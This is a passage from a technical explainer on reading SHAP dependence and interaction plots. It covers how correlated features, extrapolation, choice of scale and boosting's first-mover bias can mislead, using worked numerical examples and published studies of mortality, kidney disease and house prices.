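The simplest model in which this reading fails multiplies two features, f = x1 · x2. Suppose the features are independent and each has an average of zero. If only x1 is known, the average output is x1 · E[X2] = 0. It is also zero if only x2 is known, or if neither is. The output differs from zero only once both are known, so

φ_1 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(x1x2 − 0) = x1x2/2

The other half of the product goes to x2. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) gives the general rule for independent features. A SHAP value is the feature's separate effect, plus half of every effect it shares with one other feature, a third of every effect it shares with two others, and so on. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes the same equal division. In this model, the features have no separate effects, so SHAP divides only the shared term.

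The PDP for x1 is x1 · E[X2], which is zero everywhere. It is flat even though raising x1 by one changes the prediction by (x1 + 1)x2 − x1x2 = x2. The SHAP values are not flat, but they don't give this change either:

| x1 | x2 | Prediction | SHAP value of x1 | Change in prediction if x1 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | +6 | +3 |
| −4 | −3 | 12 | +6 | −3 |

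A SHAP value does not measure how the prediction would change if the feature changed. In the first row, x1 has a SHAP value of zero, yet raising it changes the prediction by 3. In the second and third rows, x1 has the same SHAP value, but raising it increases one prediction and reduces the other.

The slope of the dots is also misleading. Among cases with x2 = 3, the dots for x1 lie on a line with a slope of 1.5, but the model's output rises by 3 when x1 rises by one. The other 1.5 is added to the SHAP value of x2, which appears on a different plot. If x2 is equally often 3 and −3, the dots for x1 form an X. A trend line through them would be flat, like the PDP, and only the vertical spread would show that the model uses x1.

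### Checking a plot against the predictions

Günther and colleagues examine what a doctor might conclude from such a plot. Their model predicts the risk of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. On the dependence plot, most patients of about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values at 53 are around zero. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar SHAP values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk generally rises with age.

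Conclusions drawn from a dependence plot can be wrong. In a random forest of 100 deep trees, one patient's nearest neighbours had both positive and negative SHAP values for age, even when their ages were almost the same. In a boosted model, the dots around another patient formed a fairly tidy upward band, but the prediction for that patient fell when the researchers entered a higher age. The prediction depends on the SHAP values of all the features, and changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For example, a model might treat chest pain during exercise as a sign of danger only at certain ages.

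Günther and colleagues therefore propose an explanation card, which adds a check and written guidance to the plot:

1. Take the 50 cases most similar to the patient and plot their SHAP values for the feature.
2. Fit a curve through these dots.
3. For each of the 50, compute the ICE curve over the range of values found in the group, and shift it up or down until it passes through that case's dot.
4. Draw dotted lines along the highest and lowest of the shifted curves.

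The plot approximately describes how predictions change with the feature only when the dotted lines are close together. The boosted model produced a narrow band for one patient and a very wide one for another, so plots from the same model can be reliable for some cases and misleading for others. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether the cards prevent misreadings in practice.

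They also prove an error bound that depends on the vertical spread in every feature's plot. Suppose that, within a group of similar cases, the variance of each feature's SHAP values at a given value of that feature averages at most ε. Then some additive model reproduces the predictions for that group with a mean squared error of at most M²ε, where M is the number of features. With 10 features and a typical spread of 0.01, ε is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1.

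Even a plot with no vertical spread may not show what happens when one input changes. Suppose that in the product model, x2 always equals x1 in the data and both have a variance of 1. The marginal SHAP value of x1 is now (x1² − 1)/2, so the dots fall exactly on a curve, with a height of zero at both x1 = 1 and x1 = −1. But if both features equal 1 and only x1 is changed to −1, the prediction drops from 1 to −1. The ICE curves on an explanation card would show this drop.

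### How much of a model the curves capture

A different test is to try to rebuild a model's predictions from its plots. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, using four types of model and 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets. For a new case, they read off the height of each feature's curve, added the heights, and compared the total with the model's prediction. To turn SHAP dots into a curve, they divided each feature's values into 20 groups and averaged the SHAP values in each.

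The table gives R² for the real datasets, where 1 means perfect reproduction and 0 means no better than always giving the average. The last column shows R² after fitting a multiplier for each curve to correct its scale.

| Curves | As drawn | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |

SHAP curves did best, but rescaling reduced their lead over PDPs from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the difference was in the curves' scale rather than their shape. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDPs, by 0.005. This agrees with a proof in the paper that, when features are independent, the sum of the PDPs is the best possible additive summary of a model.

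The SHAP curves' lead on real data was measured on test cases with natural combinations of features. When features are correlated, the average SHAP value at a given floor area also reflects the other characteristics that flats of that size usually have. This helps the curves reproduce predictions for ordinary flats, but not for a flat with only its floor area altered. The lead therefore doesn't mean that SHAP curves are better at showing the effect of changing one input.

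Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend PDPs over SHAP for showing the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk. Their advice is compatible with these results, because a PDP shows how changing an input affects the model's predictions, while the test measured how well the curves summarise predictions for existing cases. They also advise against PDPs when features are highly correlated, where ALE is usually the safer choice.

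Selbæk and Hammer also compared marginal with path-dependent SHAP on random forests and gradient boosting. Once the dots were averaged into curves, the R² of the two versions differed by only 0.0004, although individual dots can differ considerably, as the symptom trees in the previous section showed. The comparison of methods is limited because the researchers did not try other numbers of groups and left out a real dataset on which one model's PDPs failed so badly that they dominated the averages.

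### Errors from the model and from the sample

Every curve also contains error from limited data. Heiß and colleagues separate four sources of error in PDPs and ALE. The model may be systematically wrong (model bias) or may have come out differently with another training sample (model variance). The calculation of the curve may also be systematically off (estimation bias) or depend on which cases the analyst used (estimation variance).

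The last source, estimation variance, shrinks as the number of cases grows. For a PDP, ten times as many cases cut it to a tenth. If the feature has no interactions in the model, a centred PDP has no estimation variance, because all the centred ICE curves are identical. For ALE, the variance depends on the number of cases in each interval, so small samples cause more trouble.

This affects whether to draw the curves from training data or from cases kept out of training. Held-out data are cleaner in theory, but there are usually fewer of them. In the simulation with correlated features, Heiß and colleagues also deliberately overfitted XGBoost so that it learned noise in its training data. The table shows the variance of the overfitted model's curves for x2, starting from 1,250 cases.

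| Cases used for the curve | PDP | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,250, also used for training | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 250 held out from training | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Cross-validation | 0.13 | 0.10 |

For cross-validation, Heiß and colleagues trained five models, each on four fifths of the data, drew each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves. Across all their simulations, the extra bias from using training data was negligible for PDPs. They conclude that training data are usually safe for both kinds of curve, and that cross-validation is a good alternative if the model may be overfitted. The simulations used only a few features and two types of model, and did not include SHAP. They also cite earlier work showing that SHAP can be biased on training data, so their advice may not apply to SHAP dependence plots.

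### Blood pressure and the risk of death

One of the best-known dependence plots comes from the paper that introduced TreeSHAP's medical applications. Lundberg and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict the risk of death from 79 features of 14,407 people. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, the participants were examined in a US health survey between 1971 and 1974, and a follow-up study found that 4,785 of them had died by 1992.

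The model had 6,765 trees, each up to four splits deep. Its C-statistic was 0.821, versus 0.813 for a linear model. A C-statistic of 0.821 means that the model predicted a higher risk for the person who died first in about 82% of the pairs that could be compared, while guessing would be right in 50%.

The plot shows each person as a dot, with their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) plotted against its SHAP value. The vertical axis measures log relative risk, so for a person at +0.5, blood pressure multiplies the model's predicted risk by about 1.65. The curve bends upward at higher pressures. In a separate model of kidney disease, the rise begins at 125 mmHg, and Lundberg and colleagues describe the two increases as parallel.

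The dots also spread vertically. Colouring them by age shows that, among the many participants with a reading of 180 mmHg, SHAP values were higher for younger people than for older ones. For this model, SHAP attributes a substantial increase in predicted risk to high blood pressure, and a larger increase in younger people.

The plot doesn't show exactly how one person's predicted risk would change if someone entered 140 instead of 180. Since the model has interactions, part of that change would appear in the SHAP values of age and other features. An ICE curve for that person would show the full change.

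The plot also doesn't show what would happen if a treatment lowered the person's actual blood pressure. The 79 features may leave out factors that cause both high blood pressure and early death. The effect may also depend on the treatment, since a drug and a change in diet can lower blood pressure by the same amount but affect the rest of the body differently.

Lundberg and colleagues note that the bend in the curve matches the one known from medical research, and cite a 2015 trial that randomly assigned people to intensive or standard blood pressure control. This agreement makes it more plausible that the model learned a real pattern. But the evidence about lowering blood pressure comes from the trial's random assignment, and the difference in height between two dots does not estimate the benefit of treatment.

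## Reading an interaction plot for two features

With marginal SHAP, dots at the same feature value differ in height only if the model contains an interaction. The dependence plot doesn't show which other features are involved, but SHAP interaction values do. They split each dot's height into a part for the feature alone and a part for each feature it interacts with.

### Dividing a prediction among pairs of features

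The calculation measures how far two features together depart from the sum of their separate contributions. For features i and j, and a set S of other features that are already known, the joint effect is

∇_ij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is zero if learning i changes the output by the same amount whether or not j is known. The SHAP interaction value is half the weighted average of the joint effect over all sets S that contain neither feature:

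Φ_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 (M − 1)!) ] · ∇_ij(S)

The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally, so that i gets Φ_ij and j gets the same amount as Φ_ji. What remains of a feature's SHAP value is its main effect:

Φ_ii = φ_i − Σ_{j ≠ i} Φ_ij

In the symptom tree from the section on computing SHAP values, the output is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and the four groups of patients are the same size. With two features, S can only be the empty set. For a patient with both symptoms, the joint effect is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so each symptom gets 10. Each symptom's SHAP value was 30, so its main effect is 30 − 10 = 20.

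| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 20 | 10 |
| Cough | 10 | 20 |

Each row adds up to that symptom's SHAP value. All four cells add up to 60, the difference between the prediction and the average.

The same calculation for the other patients gives:

| Patient | Prediction | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Joint effect (both halves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
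| Fever only | 0 | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Cough only | 0 | −20 | +20 | −20 |
| Neither | 0 | −20 | −20 | +20 |

In the last row, the joint effect is positive even though the patient has neither symptom, so it cannot mean that the symptoms combined to raise the predicted risk. Adding the two main effects to the average prediction of 20 would give −20, and the joint effect corrects this to 0.

A feature may also affect a model's output only through its interaction with another feature. The SHAP documentation gives an example with three independent features a, b and c, each ½ or −½, and a model that outputs 2a − 3b + 2bc. When all three equal ½, the main effects of a, b and c are 1, −1.5 and 0, and the interaction between b and c adds 0.25 to the SHAP value of each. The SHAP value of c therefore comes entirely from its interaction with b.

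For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues compute these values by running TreeSHAP once with feature j fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown. Φ_ij is half the difference between the two resulting SHAP values of i. Repeating this for all M features increases the running time from O(TLD²) to O(TMLD²), so a model with 100 features takes roughly 100 times as long as it would for ordinary SHAP values.

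### Reading the colours

The quickest way to look for an interaction is to colour the dots of a dependence plot by a second feature. Suppose the plot shows floor area in the rent model, with red dots for new buildings and blue dots for old ones. The reader can then compare the heights of the red and blue dots within a narrow vertical strip, such as flats of 78 to 82 square metres.

| What the plot looks like | What it means with marginal SHAP |
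|---|---|
| Within a strip, red dots are higher than blue dots (or lower) | The model's response to floor area varies with building age, or with something that correlates with building age |
| Within a strip, all dots have nearly the same height, but red becomes more common from left to right | Larger flats tend to be newer, and there is no sign of an interaction |
| Within a strip, the dots spread out but the colours are mixed | Floor area interacts with some other feature |

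If the model's response to floor area depends on the district, and most old buildings are in the centre, a dependence plot of floor area coloured by building age will show the colours separating even if the model never combines those two features. An interaction plot can settle whether it does. It shows the first feature on the horizontal axis, the pair's interaction value on the vertical axis, and the second feature as the colour. With marginal SHAP, the interaction value of floor area and building age is zero for every flat if the model's output is a sum of terms, none of which contains both features.

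The colours on an interaction plot usually cross. If the features are independent, the interaction values for each value of the second feature average zero over the first. In the symptom example, the joint effect for patients with a cough is +20 if they have a fever and −20 if they don't. The crossing point therefore depends on what is average in the data, and the second feature does not necessarily switch from lowering the prediction to raising it there. To find where it does, the reader has to add the second feature's main effect to the interaction values.

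Plots also differ in whether they show Φ_ij or the whole joint effect, which is twice as large. Φ_ij is the right quantity for splitting up a dependence plot, because a feature's SHAP value includes only half of the joint effect.

### Published interactions in mortality and kidney disease

Lundberg and colleagues used interaction values to examine their mortality model and a model of chronic kidney disease. They suggested medical explanations for three of the patterns they found.

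| Pair | Pattern in the plot | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure and age | High blood pressure adds more to the predicted risk of younger people | High blood pressure is less surprising in older people and may take time to become fatal |
| Sex and age | The difference in predicted risk between men and women is largest at 60 | Men of about that age die more often of cardiovascular disease |
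| White blood cells and blood urea nitrogen | A high white cell count adds more to predicted risk when urea nitrogen is also high | Inflammation and high urea nitrogen may together speed up the loss of kidney function |

The blood pressure plot is the clearest example of how the method splits up a dependence plot. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues removed the interactions from the SHAP values for blood pressure, and the remaining main effects lay almost on a single curve. The interaction with age accounted for most of the vertical spread. The plot is good evidence about the model, but it does not show why age matters, because it contains nothing about how long anybody had had high blood pressure. The same pattern could arise if the people most vulnerable to high blood pressure tended to die too young to appear among the older participants.

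The ordinary SHAP values are higher for men than for women at every age. The interaction plot of sex and age makes it easier to see how the size of this gap changes, with a peak at 60. But the model predicts death from any cause, so it cannot confirm that heart disease explains the peak. The survey also took only a few years, so the 60-year-olds were all born at about the same time. A habit more common among men of that generation, such as smoking, could produce a peak at 60 that would occur at another age in a later survey.

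The kidney model used 333 features from 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients to predict who would reach end-stage disease within four years. Healthy kidneys remove urea nitrogen, a waste product, from the blood, so a high level is partly a sign that the kidneys are already failing. A high white cell count can accompany many illnesses. Together, the two may identify sicker patients without either one speeding up the decline. Lundberg and colleagues word the explanation cautiously and cite earlier studies that link white cells to kidney decline, but the evidence for it comes from those studies, not from the interaction plot.

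### Interactions that depend on the version of SHAP

Conditional SHAP can report an interaction in a model that has none. Suppose the model outputs f = x1 + x2, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are always equal. For a case with both equal to 1:

| | Nothing known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
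| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

With conditional SHAP, knowing x1 also tells you x2. Knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 1 to 2, and learning the other then adds nothing. The joint effect is −1 because summing the two separate effects counts the same information twice.

The effect grows with the correlation. For a linear model with weights β1 and β2, and normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional joint effect works out as

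∇_12 = −ρ(β2·x1 + β1·x2)

When both weights are 1, both features equal 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the conditional joint effect is −1.8 and the model's output is 2. The marginal joint effect is zero for any correlation.

Even the sign of a genuine interaction can depend on the version of SHAP. The section on computing SHAP values described 100 patients among whom fever and cough tended to occur together. For a patient with both symptoms, the values in that section's table give a joint effect of 80 − 40 − 40 + 32 = 32 with marginal SHAP, 80 − 64 − 40 + 32 = 8 with path-dependent SHAP, and 80 − 64 − 64 + 32 = −16 with conditional SHAP. For the same model and patient, a reader could conclude that the two symptoms strengthen each other, barely interact or overlap. The rule for reading colours is therefore safe only with marginal SHAP.

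Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, study this problem in models that predict the time until an event such as death. They prove that here, too, only conditional SHAP gives an effect to a feature that has no influence of its own but is statistically linked to one that does. They also show in the proof that this effect can appear to change over time if the other feature's effect does. Simulations with dependent features agreed with the proof. Langbein and colleagues use marginal SHAP for their own interaction plots because they want to describe the model.

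### Interactions that depend on the scale

Switching from log-odds to probability can create an interaction, and so can other changes of units. Survival models often work with the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among people who have not yet had it. Suppose two favourable features each halve the hazard, and we compare someone who has both with a single background person who has neither.

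| Scale | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-hazard | 0 | −0.693 | −1.386 | 0 |
| Hazard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Chance of surviving the period | 37% | 61% | 78% | −7 points |

Langbein and colleagues prove that a model with no interactions in the log-hazard generally has them in the hazard and the survival probability. In one of their simulations, the log-hazard was a weighted sum of three independent features, and interactions still appeared on the other two scales.

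For this reason, Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, call the notion of an interaction ill-defined until someone states a model for the data. In the medical plots above, the mortality values are in log relative risk, so an interaction means that the effects on risk do not simply multiply. Two features could have no interaction on that scale and still add more deaths together than the sum of what each adds alone, which may be what a health service needs to know.

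### What a negative interaction can mean

A negative joint effect can mean that either of two features is enough, or that one stops the other from having an effect. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that the interaction value is not enough to determine which is the case. If the tree in the symptom example is changed to output 80 for patients with at least one symptom, the average becomes 60, and the joint effect for a patient with both is 80 − 80 − 80 + 60 = −20. In the original tree, which requires both symptoms, the joint effect for a patient with only a fever is also −20.

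Oh separates the two situations by comparing what a feature does on its own with what it does alongside the patient's other values. The method takes background cases and computes three averages:

- The standalone effect is the change in output when a background case receives only this feature's value from the patient.
- The effect in context is the change when the feature's value returns to the patient after a background value has replaced it.
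- The effect of the rest is the change when a background case receives all the patient's other values.

| For fever | Either symptom is enough; patient has both | Both are necessary; patient has only a fever |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone effect | +20 | +20 |
| Effect in context | 0 | 0 |
| Difference (the interaction) | −20 | −20 |
| Effect of the rest (cough) | +20 | −20 |
| Oh's label | Redundant | Gated |

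In the left column, the cough has already raised the prediction, so the fever adds nothing. In the right column, there is no cough, so the prediction stays at zero with or without a fever. The other labels are *inactive*, *standalone*, *amplified* (the context strengthens the feature's effect) and *reversed* (the context changes its direction).

In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant from gated features, while the labels were right in about three quarters of such cases. The same rules worked about as well when applied to Shapley interaction values together with the credit of the remaining features. People who already have an interaction plot can therefore often tell the two cases apart by also checking the sign of the partner's main effect. If both main effects have the same sign and the joint effect has the opposite sign, the features are probably substitutes.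 If the partner's main effect has the opposite sign to the first feature's, the partner is probably blocking the first feature.

The distinction matters in practice because features with similar SHAP values often play different roles. Across eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of the feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body mass index of 30.

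Langbein and colleagues found that, in a model predicting survival with eye cancer, a small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival but had a negative interaction. They interpret this as a sign of redundancy in the model. The signs are consistent with the two features substituting for each other, but also with the table of scales above, where two features that act entirely separately on the log-hazard have a negative interaction on the survival scale. Repeating the plot on the log-hazard scale would help to distinguish the two explanations.

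### Interactions that deeper trees add by accident

Even a correctly computed interaction may exist only in the model. Single-split trees cannot contain an interaction, but deeper trees can create one by accident. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, and a tree splits on x1 and then splits each half on x2. The two halves contain different cases, so the best threshold for x2 might be 0.1 in one half and −0.2 in the other. Moving x2 from 0 to 0.2 then changes the prediction only in the half with the 0.1 threshold, so the tree's response to x2 depends on x1. Averaging over many trees removes some of these accidental interactions but not necessarily all.

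SHAP's *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost* demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated cases, each with ten independent features and an outcome that is an exact weighted sum of them. The dependence plots had no vertical spread when the trees had a single split. When the trees were three splits deep, vertical spread appeared, and the interaction plot for one pair of features showed a seemingly clear pattern.

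The pattern remained when the analyst explained the same model on newly generated cases. New cases cannot reveal this kind of error because the model did learn the interaction. The analyst then retrained the model five times on bootstrap resamples (random samples of the original rows drawn with replacement), and the pattern seemed to disappear. The retrained models also had a different learning rate and different sampling settings, so resampling may not be the only reason. Retraining on resamples is still a sensible test, because an interaction that changes shape or vanishes whenever the model is retrained is weak evidence about the data.

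Another check is to prevent the model from using the interaction and see whether accuracy drops. XGBoost can do this with single-split trees or with constraints on which features may appear together in a branch. In a later version of the same example, SHAP reports a validation error of 0.137 for single-split trees and 0.215 for deeper ones. The two models also differed in other settings and in their number of trees, but good predictions did not require the extra depth.

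These checks can catch an interaction that appears by chance in training, but not one produced by a hidden cause, because that pattern is in the data and will reappear each time the model is trained.

### Effects that involve three or more features

A SHAP interaction matrix has cells only for single features and pairs, so the formula divides any effect that requires three features at once among those cells. For example, suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of zero, and their values in one case are 2, 2 and 3. The prediction is 12, but the expected output stays at zero until all three values are known. Each feature's SHAP value is 4. The interaction formula gives each pair a joint effect of 6, for a total of 18, and each feature a main effect of −2, which brings the total back to 12. The −2 is only an adjustment to make the values add up to the prediction,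 since none of the features has an effect on its own.

Main effects can still have some vertical spread after all pairwise interactions are removed. If the spread is large, the model probably contains interactions among three or more features.

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes interactions of any size for tree ensembles, going through each tree only once. It uses the path-dependent value function, so it shares the weaknesses of path-dependent SHAP. In one example, about a house price in California, longitude and latitude were assigned separate ordinary SHAP values. The interaction values showed that most of the credit for latitude belonged to the two features together, which makes sense because latitude alone does not identify a place.

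With larger groups, there is more than one reasonable way to share the credit, and researchers have proposed several indices:

- The *Shapley interaction index* is the basis of SHAP interaction values. Taken by itself, it does not add up to the prediction.
- *n-Shapley values* (also called n-SII or k-SII) adjust the smaller groups' values so that everything up to a chosen group size adds up. For pairs, they match the SHAP interaction matrix with its two halves combined.
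- The *Shapley-Taylor index* and *Faith-Shap* also add up to the prediction but follow different rules.

For the product of three features, the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs gives each pair 4 and each feature 0, while n-Shapley values give each pair 6 and each feature −2. Both total 12. The two indices agree when the analyst allows groups of three, because both then assign all 12 points to the triple. Langbein and colleagues note that Shapley interactions recover the separate effect of every group if the calculation includes groups of all sizes.

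Plotting every interaction is rarely practical, because a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. People who report only pairs should name the interaction index they used, because the pairwise values may include parts of interactions among three or more features.

### When the largest values are in the wrong place

An interaction can be essential to a prediction and still have a small interaction value. Vuk and colleagues tested whether TreeSHAP could find the interactions that apply to an individual case. Their simulated data had 20 independent features, each between 0 and 1. The outcome rose by 1 when all the features in a group of two to four were below a threshold, and some simulations had two such groups. They trained random forests of 500 trees on 1,000 or 10,000 noisy cases. For each of 100 new cases, they counted a group as relevant only if the case met all of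 its conditions.

TreeSHAP failed to pick out the relevant groups, even though it only had to identify the right features. A method that Vuk and colleagues designed for this kind of data did much better, although it also had to identify whether each feature was high or low. The new method is proven to find the right groups given enough data, if the features are independent and the groups do not overlap. Vuk and colleagues expect it to do worse as correlations increase.

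The arithmetic of the formula explains much of the failure. With groups of two, the threshold was about 0.71, so that half of all cases met both conditions. If the model had learned the true rule for one group perfectly, the joint effect would be:

| Conditions that the case meets | Output | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 − 0.71 − 0.71 + 0.5 ≈ +0.09 |
| One | 0 | 0 − 0.71 − 0 + 0.5 ≈ −0.21 |
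| Neither | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.5 = +0.50 |

The interaction value is smallest for the cases in which the combination takes effect, so a ranking by size can easily place it below noise. It is largest for cases that meet neither condition, just as the patient with no symptoms had a joint effect of +20. TreeSHAP measures how far the prediction is from what the two main effects would give, which is not the question in the test. To find out whether a combination of values produced a particular prediction, it is better to change those values in the model, separately and together, and compare the outputs.

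## Checking whether correlated features shaped the plot

A SHAP plot of correlated features can mislead even someone who only wants to understand the model. The plot may depend on predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur. It may also show a pattern for one feature that would appear under another feature in an equally accurate model.

### Predictions for cases that do not exist

Marginal SHAP and PDPs combine feature values from different cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, if the features include sex and pregnancy, this creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women. A tree still returns a prediction for a pregnant man, because every combination of values leads to a leaf.

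One wrong entry can then distort a whole plot. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 invented flats. Of these, 500 have 30 square metres and one bedroom and rent for €600, and 499 have 100 square metres and four bedrooms and rent for €1,600. The last flat has 130 square metres and four bedrooms and rents for €3,000, but somebody typed its floor area as 30. A tree that minimises squared error splits on bedrooms first and then gives the mistyped flat its own leaf:

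| | 1 bedroom | 4 bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m² | €600 (500 flats) | €3,000 (1 flat) |
| 100 m² | €600 (no flats) | €1,600 (499 flats) |

The tree predicts all 1,000 rents correctly. But when marginal SHAP knows only one feature and fills in the other from the background data, half of the resulting combinations fall in the cells with one flat or none. With equal numbers of ordinary small and large flats as the background, the values in euros are:

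| Flat | Nothing known | Floor area known | Bedrooms known | Both known | SHAP value of floor area | SHAP value of bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 1 bedroom | 1,100 | 1,800 | 600 | 600 | +350 | −850 |
| 100 m², 4 bedrooms | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,300 | 1,600 | −350 | +850 |

The dependence plot and the PDP for floor area both fall by €700 from the small flats to the large ones, although the large flats cost €1,000 more. Conditional SHAP gives each feature about −€250 for the small flats and +€250 for the large ones. Path-dependent SHAP is only partly better, since it gives floor area a value near zero for the large flats but still about +€350 for the small ones.

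### Evidence from simulations and house prices

Random forests make this kind of error even when the data contain no mistakes. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome equal to x1 plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained 100 forests on 200 cases each. Where there were data, the predictions correctly depended mainly on x1. Almost no cases had a high x1 and a low x2, so the leaves covering that region averaged cases from outside it. Some trees used cases where both features were high, and others used cases where both were low. The forest's average fell in between, so lowering x2 while x1 stayed high reduced the prediction.

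A larger simulation had ten features and 2,000 cases. Five features had the same weight in the true formula, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Hooker and Mentch ranked the features by permutation importance, which is the increase in a model's error when someone shuffles a feature's values. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. In linear models, the order was correct. In a variant of the simulation, more data corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong, even with 5,000 cases.

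These simulations did not include SHAP. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in SHAP values for an old dataset of Boston house prices. The paper's most accurate model was a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features. It predicted a price of $6,000 for one house, but the property tax rate's SHAP value for that house was $448,000. The SHAP calculation had used predictions as low as minus $1 million. Extrapolation had little effect on the SHAP values of a random forest and a neural network trained on the same data.

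A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a negative price. This limits the size of its errors but makes them harder to notice, as in the rent example, where every number in the calculation is a believable rent.

Unrealistic combinations of feature values can be the right choice for someone who wants to know how a model responds to inputs outside the usual range, as Molnar and colleagues point out. They are a problem when the reader takes the plot as a description of ordinary cases.

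### How boosting favours the feature it uses first

When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can predict equally well with either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe how a boosted model can come to rely mostly on one of them:

1. The first tree splits on feature A instead of the similar feature B, because A fits this sample slightly better or because random column sampling left B out.
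2. The next tree fits the remaining error. The first tree has already captured part of the pattern that A and B share, so both features are now less useful.
3. The shape of the remaining error depends on how the first tree used A, which can make another split on A slightly better than a split on B.
4. Over hundreds of trees, these small advantages add up, and A gets most of the splits and most of the SHAP credit.

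With another random seed, B might come first and get the credit instead.

The paper illustrates the third step with a simplified form of boosting that fits a straight line to one feature at a time. The outcome is A plus noise, both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The model keeps only a fraction η of each fitted line, called the learning rate. After one step on A, the remaining error is (1 − η)A plus noise. The gain from using a feature next is the square of its covariance with this error:

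gain from A = (1 − η)²

gain from B = ρ²(1 − η)²

With a correlation of 0.9, A's gain is 1/0.81 = 1.23 times B's, so the model uses A again.

Only A affects the outcome in this calculation, so it doesn't show that the choice of A is arbitrary. If the outcome is instead the average of A and B, a first step on A with η = 0.1 leaves an error whose covariance is 0.855 with A and 0.8645 with B. The next step uses B, and the two features alternate. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the bias in real models to how trees work, including thresholds, depth and random column sampling. The evidence for first-mover bias is therefore mainly experimental.

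In the most direct experiment, five equally important features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. As a single boosted model grew, its SHAP credit became more concentrated on one of the five. When the researchers averaged the SHAP values of separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat.

The size of the bias depends on the depth of the trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a formula in which the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as a similar one, or 5.3 times as many when the correlation is 0.9. Measured ratios in XGBoost were much lower:

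| Depth of trees | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

With trees ten splits deep, most of the imbalance appeared even at a correlation of 0.3, so strong correlation cannot explain all of it. These runs used a learning rate of 1.0, which is much higher than normal. In a random forest, no tree depends on the errors of earlier ones, and the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows.

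### Averaging models trained separately

If the order of early splits depends partly on chance, averaging SHAP values over separately trained models should cancel much of the arbitrariness. Caraker and colleagues tested this by repeating the whole process 50 times, from training through explanation, and ranking the features by average absolute SHAP value each time. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between repetitions, where 1 means that the order never changed.

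| What they explained | Simulated data, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer | Superconductors | California housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of models with varied settings | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| Average of models with different seeds only | 0.977 | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| Single best of 30 models | 0.958 | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| One very large model | 0.938 | not reported | 0.721 | not reported |

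The breast cancer data have 30 measurements of cell nuclei, including radius, perimeter and area, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9. On these data, a ranking from the single best model was close to useless. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 did not help, and stability was only 0.339. On the California data, where correlations are milder, the improvement from averaging was not statistically significant.

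The very large model had about 15,000 trees and was the least stable in both comparisons that included it. Correlation is only part of the reason, because even in simulated data with no correlation, it was less stable than the single best model (0.955 versus 0.972) and predicted worse. But as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the stability gap between it and the averaged models grew from 0.018 to 0.039, which fits the proposed mechanism.

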